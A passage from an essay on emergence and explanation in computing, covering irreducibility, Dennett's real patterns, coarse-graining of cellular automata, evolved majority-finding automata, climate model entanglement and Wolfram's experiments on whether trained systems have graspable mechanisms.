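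*Emergence Made Ontological?* (Huneman 2008) supports the idea with a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. They studied a collection of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule chooses the signal by counting how many machines are in each state. If the rule treats all states alike, for example by sending 0 when the same number of machines is in each state and 1 otherwise, a computer can predict the system reasonably fast. But if the rule singles out particular states, prediction becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

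Huneman concludes that the difference between systems with shortcuts and systems without them is objective, because it doesn't depend on who makes the prediction. This is a better argument than pointing to patterns that look complicated, but it has two gaps. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is also about methods that work for every system of that kind, so a particular system may still have a shortcut.

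### Counting bacteria

Tabatabaei Ghomi shows what a shortcut is with a much simpler problem. A single bacterium divides in two, its daughters divide in two, and so on, and none of them ever dies. How many are there after n generations? He compares three methods:

| Method | What it does | Steps for n generations | Steps for 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | adds one for each bacterium that divides | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,048,575 |
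| B | doubles the total once per generation | n | 20 |
| C | calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | roughly log n | 5 |

Method A simulates the colony one bacterium at a time. It does one addition in the first generation, two in the second and four in the third, so n generations take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Method B ignores individual bacteria but still goes through every generation. Method C skips most generations. For n = 20, it starts with 2, squares it to get 4, squares that to get 16, doubles it to get 32, and squares twice more to get 1,024 and then 1,048,576. All three methods give the same answer.

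If method A were the fastest possible, each further generation would double the work, and 30 generations would take over a billion additions. Predicting the colony's size would then take one addition for every cell division. If method B were the fastest, predicting a million generations would take a million doublings, whereas method C needs 25 multiplications. Method B also shows that a process can have a shortcut without a formula, because people could have predicted the result of method A by doubling even if nobody had thought of writing the answer as 2ⁿ.

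### The objection from precision

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out much less than Bedau and Wolfram suppose. He examines several ways to make Wolfram's idea exact and finds that each rules out only predictions that must cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly precise.

The result about Life patterns dying out rests on the halting problem, which rules out a single method that works for all programs but allows many methods that each work for many programs. Similarly, a problem that is very slow to solve in general can still be solved in some large cases. Trying every route through 100 towns to find the shortest would take far longer than the age of the universe. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

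The limitation to long times arises because computer scientists compare methods by how fast the work grows. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a wasteful version of method B whose work also grows in proportion to n. This version easily beats method A in the long run, but method A is quicker up to about ten generations. The best possible method in the long run may therefore be slower than another over the short run that somebody cares about.

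His main objection is that a prediction can be good without being perfectly precise. Suppose two forecasters each call six of ten rainy days correctly, one always claiming to be 90% sure and the other 60%. On the Brier score, a standard measure where zero is perfect, the overconfident forecaster gets 0.66 and the cautious one 0.48. Neither is perfect, and no forecast of anything in nature is. Irreducibility doesn't prevent someone from predicting a pinball's path very well, but not perfectly.

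This creates a dilemma for Bedau. If he demands perfect prediction, every physical system is emergent, because nobody can predict one perfectly. If he accepts good prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that emergent behaviour is unpredictable, and somebody has to decide how accurate a prediction must be. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that saying emergence comes in degrees doesn't help. When the philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure degrees of emergence by the amount of computation a simulation needs, the answer depended partly on the formal language and on what he counted as a step.

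The first half of the dilemma is convincing for pinball machines and weather, but much less so for software. A program's states are exact, and nobody has to measure them with an imperfect instrument. People also often want an exact answer, such as whether a program will delete a file. Demanding perfect prediction doesn't make every program emergent, since anyone can predict Spreading Life perfectly without running it. Huneman gives an even simpler case, a row of alternating black and white cells that all change colour at every step. Anyone who knows the starting row can work out the row at step n by checking whether n is odd.

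Bedau also has a reply to the second half. Somebody has to choose the question, including how far ahead it looks and how much error it allows, but once they have chosen it, whether a shortcut to the answer exists doesn't depend on them. In 2-2 Life, "will it spread?" can be easy to answer when "which cells will be alive at step 500?" is not, or the other way round. Huneman allows for this in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* by separating a system's objective unpredictability from the predictions people can still make at higher levels. Wolfram could accept it too. He wrote in 1984 that people could give bounds for one long-run property of class 3 and 4 automata but could not calculate it to arbitrary precision.

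These replies save the idea by narrowing it. Calling a whole program unpredictable makes little sense without saying which of its behaviours one means and how precisely one wants to predict them. Hovda's difficulty also remains when the difference in the number of steps is small. Changing what counts as a step could easily turn twenty steps into ten, though it won't turn a million into twenty.

### What counts as a simulation

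Bedau's definition also depends on a clear distinction between simulating and reasoning, but the R-pentomino shows that the two are hard to separate. Proving that it never grows again after step 1,103 takes more than running it to that step. Someone must also notice that the remaining debris consists of patterns that stay still or repeat, and that the escaping gliders won't hit anything. That argument covers all future steps, which no finite simulation could do. As far as anyone knows, the simulation is still necessary, because without it nobody would know what debris to reason about. Bedau's "only by simulation" should therefore mean that the derivation requires simulation, even if it also requires reasoning.

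Another borderline case is Hashlife, a method for running Life that the programmer Bill Gosper published in 1984. It stores what happens to each block of cells and looks up the result when the same block appears again. On very regular patterns it can jump ahead billions of steps without losing precision, though how much computation it saves depends on how often the pattern repeats. It is hard to say whether this is a fast simulation or a shortcut.

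A sceptic might add that the R-pentomino now has a shortcut, which is to look up the answer, 1,103. Bedau can fairly reply that a derivation has to start from the rule and the starting pattern, and that looking the number up relies on another person's simulation. But this means that a shortcut has to include the reasons why its answer is correct.

Thorén and Gerlee raise a different worry. Interesting systems usually have higher-level regularities that let people predict behaviour without following every part, as they can with a glider. If such regularities count as shortcuts, weak emergence may apply only to chaotic systems with no large-scale order, which people don't usually call emergent. To avoid this, they suggest asking whether anyone can derive the regularities themselves without simulation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* instead proposes adding the condition that the system's large-scale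 states be compressible.

### Before and after the run

Even behaviour with no shortcut may be predictable. Bedau accepts that someone who knows the rule and all the external conditions can predict a weakly emergent state with certainty, by simulating the system faster than it runs. Engineers do this whenever they test a copy of a program before releasing it. Their usual difficulty is not knowing what inputs the real program will receive. If a program really has no shortcut, no one can predict its behaviour with less computation than running it takes, but a faster computer can still finish that computation sooner.

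Once the run is over, nobody needs a shortcut to find out what happened, which leaves the case for tracing surprises largely intact. The R-pentomino starts like this:

```
. O O
O O .
. O .
```

Anyone can replay the run and test what caused the result. If the bottom cell is missing at the start, the other four turn into a beehive in two steps and never change again. The bottom cell is therefore a cause of the 1,103 steps of upheaval. Finding this explanation only after the run doesn't make it any worse.

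It doesn't explain why the upheaval lasts 1,103 steps instead of 900, or why six gliders escape. Nobody has a better explanation for these details than the run itself. Testing causes can also take a lot of computing, because in a system without shortcuts each change tested may require another run. If a simulation takes a day, testing a thousand changes takes one computer a thousand days. This is a practical limit, since a thousand computers could do the work in a day.

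## The view that the explanation lies at a higher level of description

A list of cells turning on and off describes the glider completely, but leaves out that something is moving. People who hold the third position think the behaviour of many surprising programs is similar. It looks inexplicable as long as people describe it cell by cell or instruction by instruction, but they can explain it once somebody finds the right larger units.

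This position is compatible with tracing every surprise to its causes. AWS explained the DynamoDB outage in terms of plans and Enactors, and a list of the processor instructions the Enactors executed would have made the explanation worse. But the position raises the questions of how to tell whether such larger units really exist and what to do when nobody can find any.

### When a pattern is real

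In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He illustrates this with pictures that each have ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots in every row, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, but let random noise change some of the dots. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The sender can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it.

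Describing the bars saves fewer bits as the noise increases. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits, so describing the bars saves roughly 800. If one in four is wrong, the exceptions need about 730 bits, and the saving is at most 170. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. This is why one of Dennett's pictures looks like pure noise, although the same program made it.

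Dennett argues that the code must be able to send any picture, so someone can't cheat by calling the first picture "A" and sending only that letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures of this size, so in the worst case a name is as long as the list of dots.

His larger example is a Game of Life board that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. Such a board might need ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who recognised that the board was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

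Dennett's criterion, however, is too easy to pass as a test of whether a higher-level explanation exists. He mentions in a footnote that a computer's "random" numbers have a very short description, the small program that generates them. The same is true of anything a short program produces from a short input, no matter how disordered it looks. A useful higher-level description must do more than shorten the data, since the code already does that.

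### Merging cells into blocks

One stricter requirement is that the larger units follow a rule of their own. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for such rules in Wolfram's 256 one-row automata. They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description by a simpler one that merges many detailed states into one:

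1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Give every possible block a colour, letting different blocks share one. This step throws information away.
3. Look for a rule that updates the row of merged cells directly.

The one condition on the new rule is that, for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then merging must give the same row as merging first and then running the new rule for one step.

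Rule 128 makes a small example. Under this rule, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Take blocks of two, and make a merged cell black (#) only if both its cells are black:

```
            original row               merged row

step 0   .. ## ## ## ## #. .. ..    . # # # # . . .
step 1   .. .# ## ## ## .. .. ..
step 2   .. .. ## ## #. .. .. ..    . . # # . . . .
```

After two steps, a block is all black only if all six cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were black at the start. So a cell in the merged row is black only if it and both its neighbours were black, which is rule 128 again.

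Other ways of merging fail. Suppose a merged cell were black whenever at least one of its two cells was. The stretches `## ## ##` and `.# .# .#` would then look the same after merging, but two steps later the middle block is still black in the first and white in the second, so no rule for the merged cells could give both results.

Rule 146 is a more surprising case because its rows look random. A cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged cells in blocks of three, making a merged cell black only if all three cells were black. The merged row then follows rule 128 exactly. This happens because three black cells in a row can only appear beneath five black cells in a row, as trying the other combinations confirms. A solid black stretch therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, whatever the colours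 of the cells around it.

This gives an exact prediction about an automaton that may have no shortcut at the level of cells, but the prediction covers little of its behaviour. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. After three steps the share is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. The merged row soon turns almost entirely white, while the original keeps producing complicated patterns that the merged description leaves out.

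Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules in some way, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. These simplifications vary a lot in quality. Their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Merging pairs of cells by the number of cars in them gives a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, much as a driver would describe them.

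Rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can, is at the other extreme. One simplification of it relies only on the fact that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the starting row. It merges each block of five cells into one, black for that sequence and white for any other, so the merged row turns white after one step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this example trivial. They correctly conclude that an automaton with no shortcut can still have predictable large-scale behaviour, but the figure of 240 doesn't mean that 240 automata have a good higher-level explanation.

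### Automata that evolved to find a majority

Programs that evolved to do a job provide stronger evidence, because their success at that job is something definite to explain. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998), Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used artificial evolution to find automata that decide whether a row starts with more black cells than white.

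The row had 149 cells joined in a ring, and because 149 is odd, there could be no tie. Each cell's next colour depended only on its own colour and those of the three cells on either side. If black cells were in the majority at the start, the whole row had to turn black within 298 steps, and otherwise it had to turn white. An ordinary program would count the cells of each colour, but each cell in the automaton has information about only seven cells and stores only its own colour. The obvious rule, under which each cell takes the majority colour of those seven, scored zero because stretches of black and white form and then stop changing. Mathematicians have proved that no two-colour rule can do the task perfectly for rows of every length.

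A rule for such an automaton is a list of 128 colours, one for each combination of seven cells. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, far too many to try. Crutchfield and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 100 random rules.
2. Test each rule on 100 new starting rows, with no credit for a row that ends up partly right.
3. Keep the best 20 rules unchanged.
4. Make 80 new ones from random pairs of those 20, by cutting both lists at the same random place and swapping the ends. Then change each colour with a probability of 0.016, or about two changes per rule.
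5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 generations.

They ran this 300 times and then gave the resulting rules a harder test: 10,000 rows in which every cell had an even chance of being black, so that most were close to a tie. Three kinds of strategy had evolved. The scores below are for one rule of each kind:

| Strategy | Runs | Score, 149 cells | Score, 599 cells | Score, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
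| always the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| expanding blocks | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| particles | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule in the table turns the row black unless the row contains at least eight adjacent white cells, in which case it expands that block until the whole row is white. Long white runs are more common when white is in the majority, so the rule works fairly well on short rows. A long row will probably contain such a run whichever colour is in the majority, so the score falls to about the level of guessing.

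The nine rules in the last group were harder to understand, even though the researchers had the complete code and could replay any run. They compared trying to learn the strategy from the 128 colours to learning how a calculator finds square roots by studying the motion of electrons in its circuits.

### The particles

They looked instead for domains, regions filled with one repeating pattern that the rule always turns into the same kind of pattern. The best rule had three: all white, all black, and a checkerboard. They then had a program blank out the domains, which left only the boundaries between them. They call these boundaries particles, because they move at fixed speeds and produce other particles when they collide:

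| On the left | On the right | How the boundary moves |
|---|---|---|
| black | white | stays where it is |
| white | checkerboard | one cell left per step |
| checkerboard | black | one cell right per step |
| black | checkerboard | three cells right per step |
| checkerboard | white | three cells left per step |

The remaining combination, white on the left and black on the right, breaks up at once, and a checkerboard starts to grow in the gap.

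Suppose the ring has settled into one white stretch of 60 cells followed by a black stretch of 89. If we ignore the width of the boundaries, this is what happens:

1. A checkerboard starts where white meets black and grows by one cell in each direction at every step.
2. At step 60, its left edge has used up the white stretch and hits the stationary boundary on the far side. The checkerboard is now 120 cells wide, and 29 black cells are left.
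3. The collision creates a boundary with black on its left and checkerboard on its right. It moves right at three cells per step, chasing the other edge of the checkerboard, which moves at one.
4. The gap closes by two cells per step, so at step 120 the two edges meet and disappear. The whole ring is black, which is correct.

Had the white stretch been longer, the right edge would have won and the ring would have turned white. The automaton compares two lengths by a race. A real run has many stretches, and the winners of the short races then race over longer distances.

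This is a mechanism in the full sense, and it also explains the mistakes. Some happen before the particles form, when the first few steps turn a slight white majority into a black one. Others happen when a small black stretch inside a large white area loses its local race, even though black has more cells in total. The second kind is more common in longer rows, which is why the score drops from 77.5% to 72.8%. Another of the nine rules does even worse on long rows, scoring 64.1% at 999 cells. Its boundaries use up black stretches twice as fast as white ones, so in one run 85 black cells lost to 64 white ones.

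Crutchfield and colleagues also followed the ancestors of the best rule. The checkerboard first appeared in generation 8, but changing the entries that keep it going did not affect the score. By generation 17, suppressing it cut the score from 59.5% to 54%. In generation 18, the boundary between black and white stopped drifting to the right, so neither colour had an advantage, and the score rose to 69.1%. Listing which of the 128 colours had changed would not have explained any of these improvements.

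### Predicting the score without the cells

If the particles carry out the computation, a model that contains only particles should score about as well as the automaton. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell built such a model in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998). It scatters particles along a row in the proportions that the real automaton produces after its first disorderly steps. It then calculates from their speeds which two will meet first, replaces them with whatever that collision produces, and repeats this until no particles are left or time runs out. The model treats particles as having no width and collisions as instantaneous, and it leaves out collisions of three or more particles.

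They compared it with five rules from one evolutionary run, in the order in which they appeared:

| Rule | Real score | Score of the particle model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The result was worst for the fourth rule because that automaton sometimes produces a long-lived temporary pattern that the list of particles doesn't include. The model also did well on a second task, in which all cells had to end up flashing in unison, but it predicted a score of 96% for the best rule, which actually scored 100%. In the model, a zigzag pattern with a period of four cells sometimes filled the ring, which cannot happen in a ring of 149 cells because 149 is not divisible by four.

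This is very good evidence that the particles carry the computation, since the model leaves out nearly everything about the cells and its scores hardly change. But the comparison is between averages over many thousands of rows, so it doesn't show that the model would get any particular row right. The model also depends on simulation, because Hordijk and colleagues had to run each automaton on 10,000 rows to find out how often each particle appears.

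### Adding compressibility to weak emergence

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* uses Dennett's test to repair Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Bedau's definition could also cover a screen of meaningless static, since static too could be derivable only by simulation. An automaton might go from one random row to another through only random rows, and nobody would call the result emergent or think it needed explaining. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the large-scale state must be compressible, meaning it has a description even slightly shorter than a full list of its cells. The idea is that people can predict emergent things at their own level, as they can with gliders, whereas static has nothing to predict.

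Dennett thought that how much noise to tolerate depends on what people want the pattern for. The paper measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, so that its definition doesn't depend on anyone's interests. (Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long data.) It also follows the philosophers Ladyman and Ross in requiring that a real pattern extend to cases nobody has observed yet. Many curves fit a share's past prices, for example, but a real pattern must also fit its future prices.

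The paper is right that Bedau's definition is too broad. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't exclude the static, for the same reason that Dennett's test was too easy. If an automaton with a short rule starts from a single black cell and produces static a million steps later, then the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps together form a very short program for that static. So the static counts as compressible, even though nobody can see any order in it.

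The requirement about unobserved cases is better at excluding static, but it raises Thorén and Gerlee's worry that good large-scale regularities make the simulation unnecessary. For example, once the majority-finding automaton has settled into stretches, one can work out the answer from a few collisions, whereas an average run takes 81 steps, or about 12,000 cell updates.

### When the larger units are missing or break down

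Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify 16 of the 256 rules: rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white. They suspect that they lacked computing power, which would make the limit a practical one. There are 65,534 ways of giving two colours to blocks of four cells, and over four billion for blocks of five, so they could not try them all.

They also argue that nearly every automaton can be simplified if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks is an enormous table, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so the table must contain a lot of regularity. Their experiments with thousands of random rules support this, though they have no proof. However, the easiest simplification to find is the trivial kind, where some block never appears again. The argument makes it likely that almost any automaton has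 some larger units, but gives no reason to expect those units to explain the behaviour in question.

Larger units can also hold together only most of the time. Dennett accepts that statements about gliders need a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches", because one stray cell can destroy a glider. Such exceptions are acceptable to someone who wants to predict what usually happens. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain a surprise, since the surprise may have occurred because the larger units broke down. OpenAI's engineers could not have explained their crashes in terms of functions and requests, because the fault lay in a gap one instruction long. The third position is therefore wrong if it means that the explanation always lies higher up. An engineer often has to use both levels, working out from the higher one what should have happened and then examining the lower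 one to see why it didn't.

### Whether the observer puts the units there

People readily see shapes in noise, so the particles may be only a way of looking at the automaton. McAllister, a philosopher of science, points out that data contain many patterns, which raises the question of how to tell which ones matter. Dennett imagines two people who both get rich betting on the same data using different patterns, each treating as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

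Crutchfield and colleagues can give a better answer for their automata. People can prove from the rule whether a region counts as a domain, and a computer can find domains that nobody would notice. Under rule 18, for example, rows look random, but in most places every second cell is white. The particles are the places where this alternation slips out of step. They move at random, and when two meet, both disappear. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved a limit on how many different results a collision between particles can have, in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*. The tests on the checkerboard are more convincing still, because suppressing it lowered the score only in the generation where it had a function according to the particle account.

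Simulations with moving agents seldom allow proofs of this kind. In *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain*, Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi (2025) tried to measure emergent behaviour instead of judging it by eye. In their simulation, each agent picks another agent it can see and steps towards it. They measured how uncertain an observer remains about whether a cell is occupied after learning whether a neighbouring cell is occupied. The result was about 0.12 bits when the agents gathered at one point, 0.14 when they oscillated in clusters, 0.93 when they drifted around together and 0.98 when they moved chaotically.

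The measure separates order from disorder well, but it does little to identify the units. The researchers discovered that the drifting agents behaved like one large agent only after they thought to plot the average position of the whole group.

Israeli and Goldenfeld answer "it is both" to the question of whether the choice of level is subjective or dictated by the system. Someone studying rule 146 can choose to track only solid blocks of three black cells, but the system determines whether those blocks follow a rule of their own.

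## The view that some programs have no explanation a person could grasp

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no larger units for 16 of Wolfram's 256 automata, and suspected that a faster computer might have found some. People who hold the fourth position think that for some programs such a search would never produce anything a person could use. They accept that the behaviour has causes and that a computer can retrace them, but think any correct account would be too long or too complicated for a person to understand.

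### Steps that nobody can check

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. He had used one term for both in his 2004 book.

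A program that a colleague wrote last week is opaque to a programmer who hasn't read it, but may stop being opaque once she has. If a simulation does a billion additions a second for a day, a million people who each checked one addition a second could check them all in about three years, but none of them would know the whole process. The simulation is therefore essentially opaque to every human being.

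In a passage from his 2004 book, quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys traced opacity in computational science to practical constraints, above all the need for speed, and concluded that the field has to stop insisting on transparency. Essential opacity is by definition a human limit, since it depends on the nature of the person who wants to know. But it can disappear without any change in people. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found an exact formula for what a simulation now works out step by step, that link between model and result would no longer be opaque.

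A lot depends on which elements "matter". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that if they are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each day, a scientist can know them. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that they all matter. This seems a serious problem for anyone who argues from opacity to the fourth position. The programs that crashed at OpenAI had executed far more instructions than anyone could read, but the engineers still explained the crashes, because only a few of those instructions caused them. A person can therefore know which steps caused a particular surprise without knowing every step of the run.

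### Models that have grown entangled

Finding the steps that mattered is harder when everything in a program affects everything else. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with climate models. People wrote these models by hand, out of sub-models for the air, the oceans, the clouds and so on, so one might expect to be able to trace a wrong result to the sub-model responsible. In 2010 Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the models have become too entangled for that. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons:

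- The sub-models influence one another throughout the run. The result comes from that interaction, and nobody can get it by running each sub-model alone and combining the answers. Lenhard and Winsberg call this fuzzy modularity.
- Modellers add kludges, which are inelegant patches that improve the performance of the whole model as it stands at the time. Nobody may know under what conditions a kludge stops working.
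- Modellers fit later parts to earlier ones, kludges included, so the early parts become hard to change.

Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that kludges and tuning are to some extent inevitable in a complex simulation, so careful programming cannot eliminate them entirely.

As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg cited projects that ran many climate models on the same task. The scientists involved had hoped to trace the models' errors to particular sub-models but had mostly put that off. O'Loughlin replies that such projects involve dozens of models from different institutions, so finding an error is much harder than in a single model. He also notes that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some of the errors.

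Scientists have successfully explained some surprising results from complex software. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example from 1995, when several climate models implied that the oceans of the Southern Hemisphere carried heat northward, away from the pole. Scientists suspected that the models' treatment of clouds was responsible. When they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the calculated heat flow turned towards the pole.

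A more recent case shows what entanglement does and doesn't prevent. The Community Earth System Model 2, an American climate model, made the last ice age far too cold. Evidence from the period suggests that the world was 4.4 to 6.8°C cooler than before industrialisation. The model gave 9.0°C. Its developers put older parts back, one at a time:

| Older part put back | Ice-age cooling in the model |
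|---|---|
| none | 9.0°C |
| turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9°C |
| droplets and ice inside clouds | 6.3°C |
| formation of cloud ice | 5.9°C |
| the whole older atmosphere | 6.3°C |

This led them to an inappropriate cap on the number of ice particles in a cloud. Removing the cap and running the cloud calculation in shorter time steps reduced the cooling to 6.4°C.

Lenhard and Winsberg could still cite the table in their favour. They wanted to know how much each sub-model contributes to an error, and the table doesn't show this. Restoring each of the three older parts on its own removes 0.1, 2.7 and 3.1°C of cooling, or 5.9°C in total, but restoring the whole older atmosphere removes only 2.7°C. The sub-models for cloud ice probably overlap in what they do, and other changes may offset them. How much of the error is due to one part therefore depends on which versions of the other parts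 are in use. This makes the question about shares a poor one, but people can still find the cap and remove it.

*Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) gives a better reason for caution: a repair to a model's clouds may work only because it offsets an error elsewhere. Testing for that requires changing parts of the model in combination. Ten parts with two versions each can make 1,024 models, and each may take weeks to run. The argument from entanglement therefore establishes only a practical limit on explanation, though a severe one.

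### Programs that just happen to work

The parts of a climate model at least have names and purposes, because people wrote them. A trained system gets its behaviour from a long series of small adjustments that nobody chooses individually. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied this process in programs small enough to draw.

He began with a one-row automaton whose cells have three colours. A cell's next colour depends on three cells, so the rule is a list of 3³ = 27 entries. The aim was a rule under which a single coloured cell grows into a pattern that lives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out:

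1. Start with a rule that makes any pattern die at once.
2. Change one entry of the list at random.
3. Undo the change if it takes the pattern's lifetime further from 40, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lifetime is 40.

This works, although one might have expected it to get stuck. Different runs ended with different rules, almost all of which seemed to reach 40 by a different route. Wolfram could see no clear procedure in any of them, only complicated patterns that died out at the right moment.

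His next system, which he calls a rule array, is closer to a neural network. Each cell at each step has its own rule, either rule 146 or rule 4. Rule 146 is the random-looking rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified. Rule 4 keeps a cell black only if it was black and both its neighbours were white. The aim this time was a lifetime of exactly 50 steps, and each mutation switched the rule at one place in the array.

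Mutation again found many solutions, most of which looked like accidents. Yet a person can build one by hand that anyone can follow. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays as it is for ever. Under rule 146 it turns white, because that rule does not keep a cell black when both its neighbours are white. So it is enough to use rule 4 everywhere except at one place, directly below the black cell, in the row where the pattern should end. Here is a version that ends at step 3:

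```
          rule used at each cell       row

step 0                                 . . # . .
step 1     4   4    4   4   4          . . # . .
step 2     4   4    4   4   4          . . # . .
step 3     4   4  146   4   4          . . . . .
```

Moving the 146 further down makes the pattern live longer. Mutation does not normally find this solution.

Wolfram also trained an array to compute a function. The position of a black cell in the top row stood for the input, and the position of one in the bottom row stood for the answer. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to the right answer across the whole range of inputs, and again he could see no mechanism. The same happened with arrays for simple logical functions. An array he laid out by hand from the function's formula was readable but considerably larger than the ones mutation found.

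He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. Training likewise picks up pieces of complicated computation that happen to do what is needed. He expects these pieces to be computationally irreducible, so he thinks people can trace all the steps of a trained system but should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what it does. He also doubts that requiring training to produce understandable systems would help, since the requirement would cut them off from the complexity that makes them powerful.

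Wolfram allows for exceptions, because he thinks any irreducible system contains pockets where simpler rules hold. People might find some of these pockets in trained systems, but he doesn't know whether they would have anything to do with what people want to explain.

### Demanding goals leave simpler programs

A year later, Wolfram's own experiments made the loophole look much larger. In *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), he mutated four-colour automata towards a wider range of goals. One goal was to produce a row of three equal blocks, in red, blue and yellow, after 50 steps. The first run he describes took about 4,000 mutations to reach it. The patterns became complicated early on, but the complexity gradually disappeared, and the final rule had an almost completely simple structure. Other runs stopped short of the exact goal, and their rules mixed disorder with what he calls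 patches of mechanism, small regions whose workings a person can describe. These patches tended to dominate more as a rule came closer to the goal.

Besides judging the patterns by eye, he measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each one. On average, the compressed size rose as mutation began and then fell as the rules approached the goal.

Another goal was for the four colours to be equally common in the row at step 50. Many of the successful rules reached equality at that step and lost it one step later. Changing the colour of a single cell also usually spoiled the result. So he altered some cells during each trial, and kept a mutation only if the rule did no worse with or without these disturbances. The rules that then solved the problem exactly tended to be simple. When he allowed even slightly inexact solutions, the complicated patterns came back.

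In his 2025 essay, Wolfram doesn't withdraw his 2024 claim. When he evolved four-colour automata to live for exactly 50 steps, most still seemed to work for no obvious reason. He suggests that this goal isn't strict enough to eliminate the complexity.

That explanation is convincing, and it weakens the earlier argument. A rule can reach a lifetime of 50 steps from one fixed start by coincidence, because only one run has to come out right. The automata that Crutchfield and colleagues evolved to find a majority had to give the right answer on many different rows, which is very unlikely to happen by coincidence, and the best rules turned out to have a mechanism. Trained AI systems are more like these majority-finders, because they have to handle a huge variety of inputs. But they don't have to be exactly right, and Wolfram found that allowing small errors is enough to bring the complexity back.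 His experiments therefore give some reason to expect a mixture of mechanism and accident in trained systems, but not to expect mechanism to be absent.

### How much the pictures can prove

Most of the evidence that Wolfram's arrays lack a mechanism is that he looked at a picture and didn't see one. The particles in the majority-finding automata were also hard to see until a program picked them out. It would be reasonable to conclude that the arrays have no mechanism only after someone had tried similar methods on them and failed.

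The search method also affects which solutions are found. In another experiment, Wolfram tried every possible mutation at each step and applied the best one. For a lifetime goal, starting from a uniform array, this produced a very mechanical solution. The same method nearly always got stuck when the task was to compute a function, so it is not a general remedy.

His strongest evidence comes from the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, where he describes checking all of the roughly two billion two-colour rules in which a cell depends on itself and two neighbours on each side. About 75 million of them produce patterns that eventually die out. Some of the longest-lived look designed, such as one that lasts 151 steps, while another seems to behave at random and then happens to die after 308. Because the search covered every rule, it cannot have missed a neater one that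 lasts 308 steps, so the complicated pattern is necessary for automata of this type. But a rule array can reach any lifetime with one well-placed exception, so the result does not carry over to richer systems, and a neural network is far richer than either a rule array or these simple automata.

Even if Wolfram is right about his arrays, they still have causal explanations. He mapped, for every place in an array, whether switching the rule there would lengthen the pattern's life, shorten it or make no difference. Such a map shows which places matter but not how they work together.

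If a trained system had no explanation shorter than its own run, the obstacle would lie in the system, and even a cleverer explainer could not find a shorter one. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning comes from the systems themselves in this way, rather than from the limitations of whoever is trying to understand them. An explainer with enough memory could still take in the long explanation, so Wolfram's argument would establish only a limit on what people can grasp. It has not yet established even that, because Wolfram assumes that the computations are irreducible and has not proved it.

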